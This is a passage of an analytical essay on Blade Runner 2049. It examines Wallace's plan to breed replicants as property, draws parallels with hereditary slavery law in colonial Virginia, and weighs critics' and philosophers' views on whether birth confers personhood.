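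Unlike Rachael, who bore a child but never raised her, Helena raised two children she had not borne. Replicant society in 2099 holds that replicants have little empathy because they never had a childhood, as SlashFilm's *Blade Runner 2099 Adds A Major Twist To The Classic Voight-Kampff Test* explains, and the authorities test them to make sure they haven't begun to feel for humans. Yet Helena, who had no childhood either, loved the two human children as her own. Greta, the human girl who administers the tests, was presumably born in the ordinary way, but she was still sold into servitude.

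## Wallace's plan to breed replicants as property

Niander Wallace would see nothing odd in Greta's case, because he thinks a company can own people who were born just as easily as people it made. He wants the hidden child in *Blade Runner 2049* as badly as the rebels do, but he doesn't share their view of what a birth would mean. He hopes for replicant births by the million and expects to own every baby. The article *Reproduction in Blade Runner 2049* describes self-replicating replicants as a business opportunity for Wallace, whereas for the underground the knowledge of Rachael's child has "messianic potential".

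### From a labour shortage to a specimen

Wallace explains the plan to Luv in a single speech, making a fairly ordinary business case in the language of angels and Eden. Every leap of civilization, he says, "was built off the back of a disposable workforce", but we "lost our stomach for slaves, unless engineered". Replicants are those engineered slaves, and he calls them angels. His admission that "there were bad angels once", quoted by Kinoafisha, presumably refers to the older models that rebelled. His good angels have taken humanity to nine new worlds, but he is dissatisfied with a number that a child can count on its fingers.

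Luv makes much the same point to K, saying in L0TUSS12's transcript that the outer colonies would never have flourished if Wallace had not bought Tyrell's company and revived its technology. In *2036: Nexus Dawn*, a short film set thirteen years earlier, Wallace argues to lawmakers that only cheap replicant labour can sustain humanity while the Earth's ecosystems collapse. He demonstrates his new model's obedience by having a replicant cut his own throat.

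Wallace wants replicants to breed because he "can only make so many" and says he needs more than anyone could ever assemble. Tyrell's method is lost and Wallace's own attempts have failed, so he needs to study a case where breeding worked.

Rachael's bones aren't enough for Wallace to work out how to breed replicants. When Luv brings Deckard to him, he compares the problem to a lock whose pins won't align even though he has found the key. He quotes Genesis, where God remembers Rachel "and opened her womb". Earlier in the same chapter, the childless Rachel gives her servant Bilhah to her husband so that Bilhah can bear children for her, which is closer to Wallace's plan. He tells Deckard that he needs "a specimen", meaning the child, "to teach them all to fly". Deckard stayed away from his daughter to prevent this. He tells K he was afraid that someone would find her and dissect her.

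Wallace's reasoning never depends on whether replicants are persons. Film Inquiry's *BLADE RUNNER & The Violence Of Civilization* argues that he doesn't need to demean a creature's humanity to justify enslaving it. He knows that he causes suffering and doesn't care, because he regards all lives as disposable for the sake of civilization. Wallace accepts that a replicant had a baby, and he wants replicants to have many more. But if this reading is right, Freysa's argument that a baby makes replicants their own masters could not persuade him.

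But his remark about engineered slaves raises a problem for the plan. If people tolerate slavery only because the slaves are engineered, they may not tolerate it once slaves are born and grow up. Wallace could answer that the descendants of engineered workers still count as engineered, but his customers would then be buying children, and he gives no reason to think they would accept that.

### The killing of the new model

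Wallace gives the speech over the body of the woman in the sack. Luv asks him whether he wants to review the new model "before shipment". He is blind and sees through small flying drones, which he controls with a device he fits behind his ear. The drones circle the woman on the floor while he feels her face and body. He notices her terror, finds it interesting, and remarks that before we even know what we are, we fear to lose it. He hushes her and goes on to talk about the nine worlds and the disposable workforce.

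Wallace then turns to her womb, which he calls "the dead space between the stars", and cuts her open. According to The Blade Runner Wiki, she collapses a few moments later and bleeds to death. Luv sheds a tear but doesn't interfere. Wallace tells Luv there is a child, orders her to bring it to him, and calls her the best angel of all.

Many viewers have wondered why Wallace kills the woman. Silliman, in *WTF Moments*, points out that a man who complains of making too few replicants has just destroyed one that works. Silliman compares this to pouring away a good cup of coffee because it can't make more coffee. A Stack Exchange user (2017) suggests that the woman was a prototype, Wallace's latest attempt at a fertile replicant, and that he killed her because the attempt had failed. The user argues that making ordinary stock one at a time in a private room would be very inefficient. Luv's words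 "before shipment" count against this explanation, since they suggest that the model was about to go on sale. Both could be true if Wallace had hoped that the new model would be fertile but meant to sell it anyway.

On any of these readings, he kills her for being barren, in a scene that feminist critics of the film have attacked. The killing need not mean that he thinks fertility gives a replicant a higher standing. A cattle farmer who slaughters a barren cow thinks the fertile ones are worth more to him, without believing that they have rights. Lady Science's *The Dead Space Between the Stars* says that Wallace's "already astronomical profits would soar" if replicants could reproduce. The way he speaks of Ana, the only person he knows of who was born to a replicant, confirms that he is thinking of property. He calls her "it" to Luv and a specimen to Deckard.

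### How long breeding would take

Wallace wants "millions, so we can be trillions more". Breeding could in principle produce that many replicants, but much more slowly than he implies. In an invented example, a factory makes 1 million replicants a year. In the alternative, Wallace closes the factory and starts with 1 million fertile replicants, whose number doubles every 25 years. If nobody dies in either case, after *t* years the factory has made *t* million replicants and the breeding population has reached 2^(*t*/25) million.

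| Years | Made by the factory | Breeding population |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 million | 2 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 16 million |
| 190 | 190 million | 194 million |
| 250 | 250 million | about 1 billion |
| 500 | 500 million | about 1 trillion |

The breeding population starts a million ahead, but the factory passes it early in the second year and stays ahead until about year 190. Even if the breeding population doubled every 15 years, it would need about a century to catch up. At the slower growth rate, about a third of the replicants would soon be under fifteen and would need food and care before they could do an adult's work, whereas the replicants Wallace makes now can start work the day they are made.

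Breeding is a poor way to relieve a labour shortage within the lifetime of anyone alive in 2049. For several generations, Wallace would do better to build a second factory, which would double his output at once. Breeding would eventually produce more workers because its growth compounds, and if he wants trillions of them, a factory with a fixed output would take a million years to supply the first trillion. But he could also keep adding factories, especially with replicants to build and run them. Wallace says he could never assemble enough replicants, but he doesn't say what would stop him.

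Wallace could both manufacture and breed replicants. If the factory kept running and everything it made was fertile, he would have about 540 million replicants after a century instead of 100 million. Distant colonies could also raise their own workers instead of waiting for deliveries. But just as a farmer who can save seed buys less of it, a mining company with fertile replicants might never need to order from Wallace again. To profit from the births, he would have to own the children or charge his customers for them, so the plan needs a rule about who owns a child whose mother is property.

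### Slaves by birth

The English colony of Virginia adopted such a rule in 1662. Its assembly noted doubts about whether the child of an Englishman and a Black woman was slave or free, and enacted that all children born in the colony would be "held bond or free only according to the condition of the mother" (Vancouver Island University, *Virginia Slave Laws, 1660s*, spelling modernized). Historians call the principle *partus sequitur ventrem*, Latin that the Eisenberg Institute for Historical Studies translates literally as "offspring follows belly".

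The rule reversed English common law, under which legal status and inheritance usually passed through the father, as Macmillan's *Document 2.4 Virginia Slave Law, 1662* explains. Elizabeth Keye, the daughter of an Englishman and an enslaved woman, had won her freedom in a Virginia court a few years earlier. Jennifer Morgan (2018), in *Partus sequitur ventrem*, argues that her case compelled the legislators to state openly a logic that slave markets and probate courts already relied on. Few colonial slave codes spelled out the status of these children. Morgan writes that hereditary slavery had depended from the start on an understanding that tied enslaved women's reproductive lives to the institution.

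Colonial judges did not share Freysa's premise that what is born is not a product. According to AAIHS's *Sexuality, History, and Britain's Colonial Legacy*, they decided the status of enslaved women's children under the law of property and animal husbandry instead of the law of inheritance and bastardy, which they had used before. A child then belonged automatically to the mother's enslaver, much as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow.

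K's guess that being born means having a soul would not have helped either. In 1667 the Virginia assembly considered the baptism of children who were "slaves by birth". Christians baptize people because they believe people have souls to save. Yet Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020) lists the resulting act among related laws, under a title declaring that baptism does not exempt slaves from bondage. The legislators could grant that these children had been born and had souls, and still keep them as property.

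The rule made owners rich. In *Making Partus*, Wulf (2023) describes how it let enslavers create "lineages of enslavement" that benefited their own heirs. She quotes Morgan's *Reckoning with Slavery*, which says that for an enslaved woman "all that your body could do was harnessed to accumulate capital for another". Her owner profited from her work in the fields and from her children, whom he could put to work, sell, or leave to his own sons and daughters.

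Births mattered even more after the United States banned the import of slaves in 1808. A census table from LEARN NC (2009) lists 1,191,362 enslaved people in 1810 and 3,953,760 in 1860, more than three times as many. Smugglers brought in some people during those years, and the country annexed territory where others were already enslaved, but most of the increase came from births. The American Social History Project notes that almost everywhere else in the Americas, slave populations did not grow by reproduction. Of the roughly 11 million enslaved people traders brought to the Western Hemisphere, only about 450,000 went to the United States.

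In these figures, the enslaved population doubled about every 29 years despite the deaths that the invented example leaves out, so 25 years is a reasonable assumption for replicants who never die. At the historical rate, Wallace's breeders would need about 225 years to overtake the factory. American slaveholders had no such factory, and after the legal trade from Africa ended, births were almost their only source of new slaves.

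Like Wallace, American slaveholders wanted workers for newly settled land. Between 1790 and 1860, according to the American Social History Project, a million enslaved people moved from the coast to newer cotton states such as Alabama, Mississippi and Texas. Migrating slaveholders took some of them along, and traders bought and sold many of the rest. Historians disagree about how often owners deliberately arranged births, but an owner on the coast could profit even from a birth he had not arranged, because planters further west would pay for the child.

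Under the Virginia rule, Wallace could claim Ana as property even if Deckard is human, because her mother belonged to Tyrell and Wallace bought what remained of Tyrell's company. Under the older English rule, Ana's status would depend on her father, and the screenwriters have left open whether Deckard is human. Nobody in the film mentions a law on children born to replicants, probably because nobody expected replicants to reproduce.

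### Biopower and biovalue

In a chapter on the film, Ferrier interprets the conflict over the child using the forms of power distinguished by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. **Sovereign power**, the older form, is a ruler's right to kill subjects or let them live. **Biopower**, which Foucault thought had become important by the nineteenth century, is power over the life of a whole population. Officials exercise it when they track birth rates, deaths and disease and try to change them. Foucault called it the power to "make live and let die".

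On Ferrier's reading, the police exercise sovereign power over replicants, since they may kill any who disobey, while Wallace wants to make replicants live and increase their number. This explains why the two sides treat the same child so differently. Joshi sees the child as a threat to the line between those the state protects and those it may kill, but Wallace sees a way to get replicants to reproduce, which none currently do. Yet Wallace also exercises the right to kill when he cuts open the new model.

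Ferrier also argues that replicants who could procreate would be a population with a future rather than just a group of workers, and that the state would have a duty to protect the life of anyone born into it. It could then "no longer go uncontested that they are slaves". The last claim is modest enough to be true. The duty to protect is much more doubtful, because enslaved Americans were already a population in every sense that Ferrier needs. They had families and a history, and census officials counted them every ten years, yet the state used the counts and protected the owners. Ferrier also reports that Foucault thought biopower relied on racism to justify killing in the name of the state, so Foucault did not expect those who manage life to value all of it equally.

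A second term, **biovalue**, describes Wallace's interest in replicant bodies more directly. The social scientist Catherine Waldby uses it to mean, roughly, the value that people gain by using the biological properties of bodies. Her book on the subject discusses the Visible Human Project, which turned the corpses of a man and a woman into a digital atlas of anatomy. Texas had executed the man for murder, and his body became useful to medicine after the state had judged his life worthless. Critical Posthumanism, a website on posthumanist thought, quotes Waldby's remark that biological work can redeem "bodily matter that is deemed socially valueless" for the benefit of people whom society does value. The site applies this idea to fertile replicants, whose wombs would give the human economy a new source of labour.

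Replicants are socially valueless only in the sense that nobody in power cares what happens to them for their own sake. Luv sells them to drilling companies without any promise of offspring, so fertility would add a second kind of value to bodies that Wallace already exploits. In this respect, replicant women would resemble the enslaved women in Morgan's work more than the dead man in Waldby's.

In *The Slave Episteme in Biocapitalism*, Weinbaum argues, without referring to the film, that the way of thinking about reproduction that sustained slavery survives in biocapitalism, her term for an economy that treats human reproductive bodies and their products as commodities. If she is right, Wallace's plan has a parallel in the present as well as in the slavery of 1860. Still, a woman who carries a child for pay under a contract, however unfair the terms, can keep her own later children, and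 no one can inherit her as property. Replicant mothers under Wallace's plan would have neither protection.

### How far the parallel holds

The parallel with American slavery is closest on birth, the point that matters most for Freysa's argument. Nobody doubted that enslaved people had been born, yet for two centuries courts and markets treated them as property and treated their birth as the reason. A replicant baby would not have to break this system, because an owner could use the birth to claim the baby. Freysa could rightly reply that slavery was wrong whatever the courts said. But it was wrong because enslaved people were persons, and nobody needed to prove they had been born to show that it was wrong. If replicants are persons too, owning them is just as wrong when they are manufactured.

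The cases differ in other respects. The first people whom traders enslaved in Africa had been free, or at least had free ancestors, and the traders had to take them from where they lived. Wallace's replicants have never had any other life, which makes it easier for their owners to pretend that nothing was taken from them. Slaveholders also had to enforce obedience with whips and patrols, while Wallace tries to build it into replicants when he manufactures them.

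That last difference would shrink as soon as his plan succeeded. Ferrier points out that the offspring of replicants would presumably not be programmed to obey. They would also grow up with their own memories, so Wallace could no longer rely on implanted ones to keep them stable. Like a Virginia planter, he would have workers who had never agreed to work for him and might run away. Ana, the only such child in the film, works for him as a subcontractor and has refused his offer to buy her out.

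## Whether the film itself ties personhood to the womb

Wallace, Freysa, Joshi and K all believe that Rachael's child changes something, but a film can show what its characters believe without presenting the belief as true. Viewers of a drama about the Salem witch trials, for example, won't suppose that the screenwriter shares the characters' belief in witches unless the drama shows real witchcraft. Some critics think *Blade Runner 2049* presents birth as what makes a being human, and others think it only depicts a society that believes this.

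The plot is the best evidence of whether the film ties personhood to the womb. If a belief turns out to be true in the story, the film-makers have endorsed it. They can also endorse it by rewarding the characters who act on it, or through images and music, which no character controls. Dialogue is weaker evidence, especially when the speaker is a villain or later learns that he was wrong. The answer also depends on what a critic means by "humanity", because many of the reviews treat belonging to the human species, having a soul and deserving to be free as the same thing, though they are different.

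### From the mind to the womb

In *Reproduction in Blade Runner 2049*, the historian Lavinia Maddaluno compares the film with other recent stories about artificial beings. In *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his operating system, and in *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer has to judge whether a robot is conscious. She argues that Villeneuve's film instead locates humanity "not in the mind, but in the womb". Replicants already think and feel as we do, so only the ability to breed separates them from us.

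This describes the society in the film well enough, but much of Maddaluno's evidence comes from the characters. She cites Joshi's alarm, K's hope that he was born rather than made, and the Bible verse that Wallace quotes. Her remarks on the dead tree are better evidence of what the film-makers think. The tree marks a grave and then leads K to the secret of a birth, so it changes from a tree of death into the biblical tree of life. Jacobin's *No Future* (2017) similarly observes that the farmland in the opening scene yields only worms, "like a corpse". After two hours of dust and scrap, viewers are likely to welcome a birth whatever they think of Freysa's reasoning.

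Still, the film as Maddaluno describes it gives viewers a reason to reject the line she says it draws. If they can see that replicants think and feel as humans do, they may well conclude that society has made a terrible mistake in enslaving replicants for being sterile.

In *Real Life*, Sasha Geffen objects that the replicants of *Blade Runner 2049* long for a nuclear family as soon as they learn that they could have one. Geffen draws on "A Cyborg Manifesto", an essay from the 1980s in which the feminist theorist Donna Haraway imagined a being, part organism and part machine, that has no natural origin and doesn't miss one. Unlike Frankenstein's monster, who begs his maker for a mate, Haraway's cyborg doesn't expect to be given one, and it "does not dream of community on the model of the organic family". Geffen thinks that the artificial characters in *Her* and *Ex Machina* come close to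 this ideal, since they want to live on their own terms. The replicants remind Geffen instead of David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, whose makers programmed him to attach himself to a mother.

The objection is a little unfair to the replicants. American slaveholders sold children away from their parents, and nobody needed a theory about what makes people human to want to keep a family together. Geffen argues more convincingly that the replicants base their self-worth on the family, and that the film presents this as a desire they reached by themselves. In K's case, though, the idea came largely from Joi. Paste's *Blade Runner 2049 Knows You Aren’t Special* points out that advertisements for Joi promise buyers "everything you want to hear", and it treats her flattery as one way K's society keeps him believing that he is special. If so, K's longing for a mother comes partly from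 a product that Wallace sold him.

An article in Lady Science calls reproduction "the fulcrum of the world" in the film. Wallace hopes that births will multiply his workforce, the rebels hope that a birth will free them, and K's redemption depends on reuniting Deckard's family. The article adds that the film contrasts Deckard and Rachael with a city where everyone who sells sex is female or looks it, which makes Rachael the one Madonna in a world of whores. It concludes that the film, for all its ambition, defines being human by the ability to reproduce, ideally within a heterosexual couple.

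The article describes the film's structure correctly, but that structure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A plot can revolve around the womb without implying that the womb makes anyone a person. The article also treats the barren womb as the worst horror in the film's world, and takes its title from Wallace's description of a woman's womb. But Wallace says this just before he murders her, and it would be strange to take his opinion of her as the film's.

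In *Replicants and Reproduction*, the anthropologist Emma Louise Backe compares the film with *Orphan Black*, a series in which scientists design a group of female clones to be sterile, but one of them, Sarah, has a daughter anyway. Backe notes that the writers ask whether Sarah can be a good parent, not whether she has become more human. Another of the clones adopts. Backe argues that in *Blade Runner 2049*, Rachael becomes a symbol, and none of the women has much power over her own relationships. Ana is important mainly because of her biology and what she means to the men around her.

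The comparison shows that the film-makers had a choice, and Backe is right that they tell viewers almost nothing about Rachael's wishes. In the 1982 film, Deckard blocks her way out of his apartment and orders her to say that she wants him. Geffen finds the scene more coercive than consensual. Backe calls it an assault, and she thinks the sequel tries to absolve Deckard of it by making the pair the parents of a miracle. The rebels revere what Rachael's body did, and the film gives viewers little else about her to admire, which supports Maddaluno's contrast between mind and womb. Backe overreaches when she writes that Ana, as a woman, is biologically capable of continuing replicant reproduction, because she infers Ana's fertility from her sex, which is the sort of inference she criticizes.

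### The child as the future

Several critics connect the film with "reproductive futurism", a term from the literary theorist Lee Edelman's *No Future* (2004). *Make This a Different Future*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes it as investing all our hopes for the future in our children. Edelman criticizes the way politicians of every party say they are fighting for the children, which is hard to object to because nobody can be against children. This makes people whose lives don't lead to parenthood, especially gay people, look like enemies of the future. The child in these speeches is imagined, and adults may make sacrifices for it while neglecting actual children.

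The rebels' cause fits this description well. Thousands of living replicants have grievances, but Freysa pins their hopes on one hidden child and is ready to have the child's father killed to protect her. The orphanage scene fits even better. K, looking for a miraculous child, walks past rows of working children, takes the wooden horse, and leaves. No one mentions the ordinary children again, and the film never returns to the orphanage, though the film-makers may have meant this as irony.

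*Reproductive Futurism and the Woman Problem in the Films of Denis Villeneuve* (2023) finds the same pattern across the director's career. It disagrees with Backe about agency, arguing that the women in Villeneuve's films have their own purposes and often serve as the moral centre. But it criticises how he keeps defining them in relation to children, procreation and family lines. His first two features offer some support. In Parker-Flynn's summary, the heroine of one decides to have a baby after nearly dying in an accident, and the other follows a woman after an abortion.

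But reproductive futurism is a theory about where people place their hopes, not about who counts as a person. A society can worship children and treat the childless unfairly without doubting that the childless are persons. The film also departs from the pattern in that the child everyone is looking for is a woman in her late twenties with a job. When Deckard meets her, nothing suggests that anyone expects her to have children.

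### Approving versions of the same reading

Some critics also think the film celebrates birth, and welcome this. Asay (2017), in *How ‘Blade Runner 2049’ is strangely pro-life*, writes that the film "unequivocally insists" that there is something miraculous about birth and conception, though he allows that the filmmakers may not have intended this. Joshi's order to erase the child reminds him of abortion. He thinks replicants would be right to see the conception as a sign that they belong to a greater design than their manufacturer's.

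Asay concedes that the film is ambiguous here, because the conception may have been man-made, as Wallace claims. He also undermines his own reading when he writes that replicants eat, breathe and make it violently clear that they don't want to die. He offers Wallace's killing of the new model as an example of a culture that refuses to see replicants as alive. If that killing is an outrage, the woman's claim to live can't depend on having grown in a womb, because she came out of a plastic sack.

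The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American research group that opposes abortion, published a similar review. Jeffery's *Blade Runner* describes a world where the soil is barren and pornography has made the people barren too. Jeffery believes the film answers this with "a simple presentation of the parent-child relationship" and takes Sapper's remark about the miracle to sum up "Villeneuve's faith in family". The crowded orphanage makes the claim about barren people doubtful. The claim about family is more plausible, but it concerns a relationship and has little to do with gestation. Deckard neither carried nor raised Ana. He showed his love by staying away for nearly three decades and then refusing to betray the people who hid her.

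Parker-Flynn approves of the film's link between personhood and childbirth for feminist reasons. She finds the film "surprisingly feminist" and thinks reviewers who complain about its male point of view have missed that the film means to show that view as destructive. She connects Freysa's speech with *Of Woman Born*, Adrienne Rich's book about motherhood, and says the replicants can at last call themselves more human than human because one of them has had a child. She calls this "an equal affirmation of maternity and humanity". The audience expects Ryan Gosling's character to be the lost son, but the child turns out to be a daughter.

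Parker-Flynn agrees with Maddaluno that the film gives birth a special power, and with Asay that this is good, though she and Asay would probably disagree about most other questions about motherhood. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all three rely heavily on what Sapper, K and Freysa say.

### K after he learns the truth

The argument that the film does not tie personhood to the womb begins with K's guess that to be born is to have a soul. He offers it to explain why killing the child would be worse than killing Sapper, so he must mean both that everyone who was born has a soul and that anyone who was not born lacks one. K seems to be a counterexample to the second claim. He was made, and after Freysa tells him so, he risks his life to save a man he hardly knows.

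Wester gives the fullest version of this defence in *The Anti-Naturalism of Blade Runner 2049*. She is answering an article in the magazine i-D, which complained that the film's message to women who don't give birth is that they aren't real women. Wester replies that the slave society in the film ranks born people above manufactured ones, and that the film-makers present this as an injustice, as they do the giant naked advertisements. Her best evidence is the plot, in which clues persuade viewers that K is the child. They grow fond of the idea that he is special and, without noticing, start to rank him higher for having been born. When Freysa reveals that the child was a girl, they have to decide whether they think less of him.

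This explains why the clues about K's birth turn out to be false, which critics of the film mostly leave unexplained. If the film-makers had wanted viewers to honour K for his birth, they could have let the clues be true. Wester also borrows an idea from the feminist collective Laboria Cuboniks, whose manifesto objects to defending gay people on the grounds that they were "born this way", because this still treats being natural as what makes something acceptable. Freysa's appeal to the baby has the same weakness, since it accepts the slave-owners' view that nature determines who deserves to be free.

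Collider says the twist turns K's story from one of destiny into one of choice, and that "the power to choose is the most human thing of all". Paste's Kenneth Lowe makes much the same point. By the end, K has received orders from the police and the rebels, and Wallace's people have tried to kill him. He hides Deckard from all of them. Outside Ana's laboratory, Deckard asks K why he did it, and who Deckard is to him. As The Escapist observes, K only tells him to go and meet his daughter, and Deckard is in fact nothing to him. The rescue therefore proves much more about K's power to choose than it would have if he were Deckard's son.

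One objection is that K's belief in his own birth set him free. He fails the police test and lies to Joshi while he still thinks he is the child. Perhaps he could never have begun to disobey without that belief, so birth would matter at least as an idea. But a false belief couldn't have given K a capacity that only the born possess. He must already have been able to disobey, much as a patient who gets out of bed after taking a sugar pill must already have been able to walk. K also goes on disobeying once he knows the truth. Strange Horizons, which says that the film defines "real" as born and not made, notes that he is downcast when he learns he isn't special but "persists in saving Deckard all the same".

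The defenders disagree about when K became a person. In *What it Means to be Human*, Pötter argues that K "had a soul all along". He replaces "soul" with consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be K. He reasons that if consciousness depends on the body, a close copy of a human body should be conscious too. He adds that feelings help a vulnerable creature stay alive by signalling its most urgent needs, and K is plainly vulnerable. The argument supports the view that K is conscious, but it is weaker as evidence about the film because most of its premises come from neuroscience and philosophy. Pötter does point out, however, that K visibly feels sadness, rage and hope.

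On a rival view, K becomes human only through what he does. The Christian Research Institute's *Finitude and Freedom in Blade Runner 2049* reads the film as existentialist and says that being human "is not a given; it is an achievement". It says one character achieves humanity by choosing a sacrificial death. This fits K's last hours, but it also implies that the woman in the sack never became human, because she lived for a few minutes and had no chance to achieve anything. Her terror and Luv's tear make more sense if she already matters, as Pötter's view implies.

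### What the film-makers have said

The screenwriters' remarks mostly support the view that the film does not tie personhood to the womb. Michael Green told Den of Geek that the idea of "growing a soul vs. being born with one" affected the arc of almost every character, K and Joi most of all. Hampton Fancher told the Los Angeles Times that he first imagined K as a man who follows rules like a machine, and pictured a handbook that "turns into a poem through his experiences and his ordeal and love". Fancher doesn't include birth in that list. K came from a short story he had already written. He thought of the child later, as "a genesis idea", when he was travelling to London to meet Ridley Scott and was desperate for more material.

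Green also said that the possibility of a child "spoke to me of a moment of speciation". The word is puzzling because speciation in biology usually means that one population divides into groups that can no longer breed with each other. If Deckard is human, Ana's birth is evidence that humans and replicants can breed with each other. Green may only have meant that something new had come into the world. Saying that the birth begins a new species is different from saying it proves that replicants are already persons.

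Villeneuve has said less about the story's meaning, and he declined to explain the ending to the South China Morning Post. Some fans suspected that K was human or Ana's twin, which would make him a poor example of what someone who was never born can do. But in Fandom's *‘Blade Runner 2049’ Director Debunks Fan Theories*, Villeneuve says that K "is obviously a replicant".

Villeneuve told ScreenCrush that the script called for a tour of the replicant factories, but he cut it because it made him uncomfortable and because Scott wanted to preserve the mystery. The film instead shows a replicant's body sliding out of a bag in a wide shot, with no machinery in sight. Villeneuve wanted it to feel like "a sacred experience, almost like a religious experience", though "not like a real birth". Although he distinguishes the manufactured woman's arrival from a real birth, he gives it a solemnity that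 the rebels reserve for Ana's birth. He even called it a birth when he told Fandom that replicants receive their memories "before the birth".

Interviews show what the filmmakers intended, but audiences may take away something else. The scene's solemnity, however, is visible in the film itself, and it would be an odd choice if the director thought a life was sacred because it came from a womb.

### Who gets what at the end

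Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the ending. Slavoj Žižek, in an essay for The Philosophical Salon, notes that K gives up the illusion that he is exceptional and then sacrifices himself for Ana, "the true exceptional figure everyone is looking for". K's death brings a father and daughter together. By hiding Deckard from the rebels as well as from Wallace and the police, K also treats the family as outside the struggle between masters and slaves, as if both sides were equally brutal. Žižek calls this a "conservative-humanist twist". A critic in Lightspeed complains that the film stops being about K as soon as he learns he wasn't born.

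Lightspeed's complaint is exaggerated. The camera stays with K through his encounter with the giant Joi, the rescue and the fight with Luv, and leaves him only as he lies on the steps. But the final shot is of Deckard and Ana, and K says that "all the best memories are hers". He could have spent his last hours freeing someone from the orphanage or from Wallace's showroom. The film-makers had him reunite a biological family instead, and critics who think the film-makers revere birth can explain this choice more easily than Wester can.

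Žižek's own account of the film's message doesn't fit the womb reading, though. He takes the message to be one of liberal tolerance, that we should give human rights to androids with human feelings. That standard concerns the mind, so a replicant could meet it whether or not any replicant had ever given birth. Žižek even asks whether Joi, who has no body, should qualify. He dislikes the message because it assumes that the arrival of androids would leave humanity unchanged.

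Replicants are also still slaves when the film ends, apart from those in hiding, and K's rescue of Deckard does nothing for the women in Wallace's sacks. This is a fair complaint about the film's politics, but it is poor evidence that the film ties personhood to birth, because the birth hasn't freed anyone either. Almost nothing the characters expect from the child happens. Joshi's war doesn't break out, Wallace doesn't learn to breed replicants, Freysa doesn't present Ana to the world, and K turns out not to be the child. The underground does draw courage from the birth, but an article in Bright Lights Film Journal calls the group's planned revolution "pretty sinister", so it isn't obvious that viewers should admire the result.

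Ana also does nothing that marks her as a different sort of being from K. Her gift for making memories comes closest, but she attributes it to a life spent in a sealed room, where she could see the world only by imagining it.

The last images favour K. As he lies on the steps, the score returns to the theme that plays in the first film when Roy Batty, a replicant, dies in the rain after saving Deckard's life. K looks at the snow settling on his hand. Indoors, Ana holds out her hand in simulated snow that she is designing for someone's memory. The interviewer for Fandom remarked on the visual link between the two. It reverses what K used to believe about them, because he touches real snow although he was manufactured, while Ana, who was born, touches a copy.

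The plot and these images make it unlikely that the film presents birth as a criterion of personhood, but it may still favour characters who were born in a milder way. In Green's phrase, some characters are born with a soul and others have to grow one. K dies in the course of growing his, while Ana never has to do anything to show that she has one.

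## Whether it matters how a being came to exist

If Ana has a higher standing than K, it can only be because she was born and he was made. Whether she or anyone else can have children is a separate matter. The best reasons for caring about origin come from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the theologian Oliver O'Donovan, none of whom discussed replicants.

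### Arendt on new beginnings

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt roots human freedom in **natality**, the fact that people come into the world as newcomers. Every newborn is somebody who has never existed before, and as she grows up she can do things that nobody predicted. Arendt describes speaking and acting among other people as "like a second birth". She ends her chapter on action with the words "A child has been born unto us", much the same verse that Wallace asks Luv to pronounce.

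Someone who wanted to use natality against replicants would have to argue like this:

1. A person is a being who can begin something new.
2. Only those who were born can do that.
3. Replicants were not born.
4. So replicants are not persons.

Arendt never made this argument, and her source for the idea of beginning counts against the second premise. She takes the idea from Augustine, who wrote that man was created so that there would be a beginning. Augustine meant Adam, who has no mother or childhood in Genesis and in this respect is more like K than Ana. If Adam could begin something, a newcomer doesn't need to be born to do so.

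K does things with Ana's memory that she never did. He follows it to the orphanage furnace and then to Deckard, and nobody who built or employed him foresaw that he would end up hiding Deckard from all of them. His actions count against a possible defense of the argument, which is that replicants aren't really new because they start with memories from someone else's life. Arendt's idea works better as a criticism of Wallace, who wants millions of newcomers only if none of them ever begins anything.

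### Habermas on the designer and the designed

Habermas drew on Arendt in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001; English translation 2003), a book about selecting and altering embryos. He asked what would happen to a young woman who learned that somebody else had chosen her genes to suit a plan. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People can live as equals only if each can see herself as the author of her own life.
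2. A child can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she can't argue with a genetic programme.
3. So a designer settles part of another person's life for good, and she can never do the same to him.
4. So the designed person cannot stand as an equal to her designer.

In the 1982 film, when Roy Batty demands a longer life, Tyrell discusses the biochemistry with him and explains that nobody can revise the code once it is established. Tyrell has fixed the length of Roy's life, but Roy will never have any say in Tyrell's design.

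One objection is that people whose genes came to them by chance never agreed to them and can't revise them either. Habermas would answer that only a designed person's genes reflect someone else's plans for her. That difference explains why she might resent her designer, but not why she would be less than his equal. A pedestrian paralysed by a drunk driver can't undo the injury or do the same to him, yet she is still his equal and can demand that he answer for it. Roy makes the same kind of demand when he argues with the man who chose his genes, even though he can't change them.

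The obedience that Wallace builds into his replicants is more worrying than a gene for green eyes, because a being who could never object would have no way to be anyone's equal in practice. Habermas allows genetic treatment that prevents a serious disease because he thinks we can presume the future person would agree to it, but nobody could presume that K would agree to a design that made him easier to own.

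These arguments count against Wallace. Habermas worries that designed people will find it hard to think of themselves as free and equal, but he doesn't propose giving them fewer rights. In an earlier article against cloning, he compared the clone's position to slavery, which works as a criticism only if the clone ought to be free. Similarly, Wallace wronged K by designing him as a servant only if K is the sort of being who should have been his equal.

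### O'Donovan on begetting and making

O'Donovan's argument has a much older source. In 325, bishops meeting at Nicaea drew up the Nicene Creed against the followers of Arius, who held that the Son of God was the first and highest of God's creatures. The bishops declared that the Son is "begotten, not made" and of one substance with the Father. Joi's "born, not made" sounds like an echo of that phrase.

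In *Begotten or Made?* (1984), O'Donovan, an Anglican, applied the distinction to human reproduction. People beget children who share their nature, whatever the parents may have wanted, but they make things according to their own plans and are superior to what they make. He feared that in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, would lead people to see children as things they had made and could therefore use as they liked.

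Even if whatever we beget is our equal, it doesn't follow that replicants, whom humans made rather than begot, are not our equals. Similarly, the children of French parents are French, but so are many people with foreign parents. The argument against replicants needs a further premise, that whatever we make is beneath us, and the creed doesn't supply it. God is above his creatures because he is God, not because he made them. In Genesis, God makes Adam, while Eve gives birth to Cain, but theologians don't conclude from this that Adam was inferior to his son.

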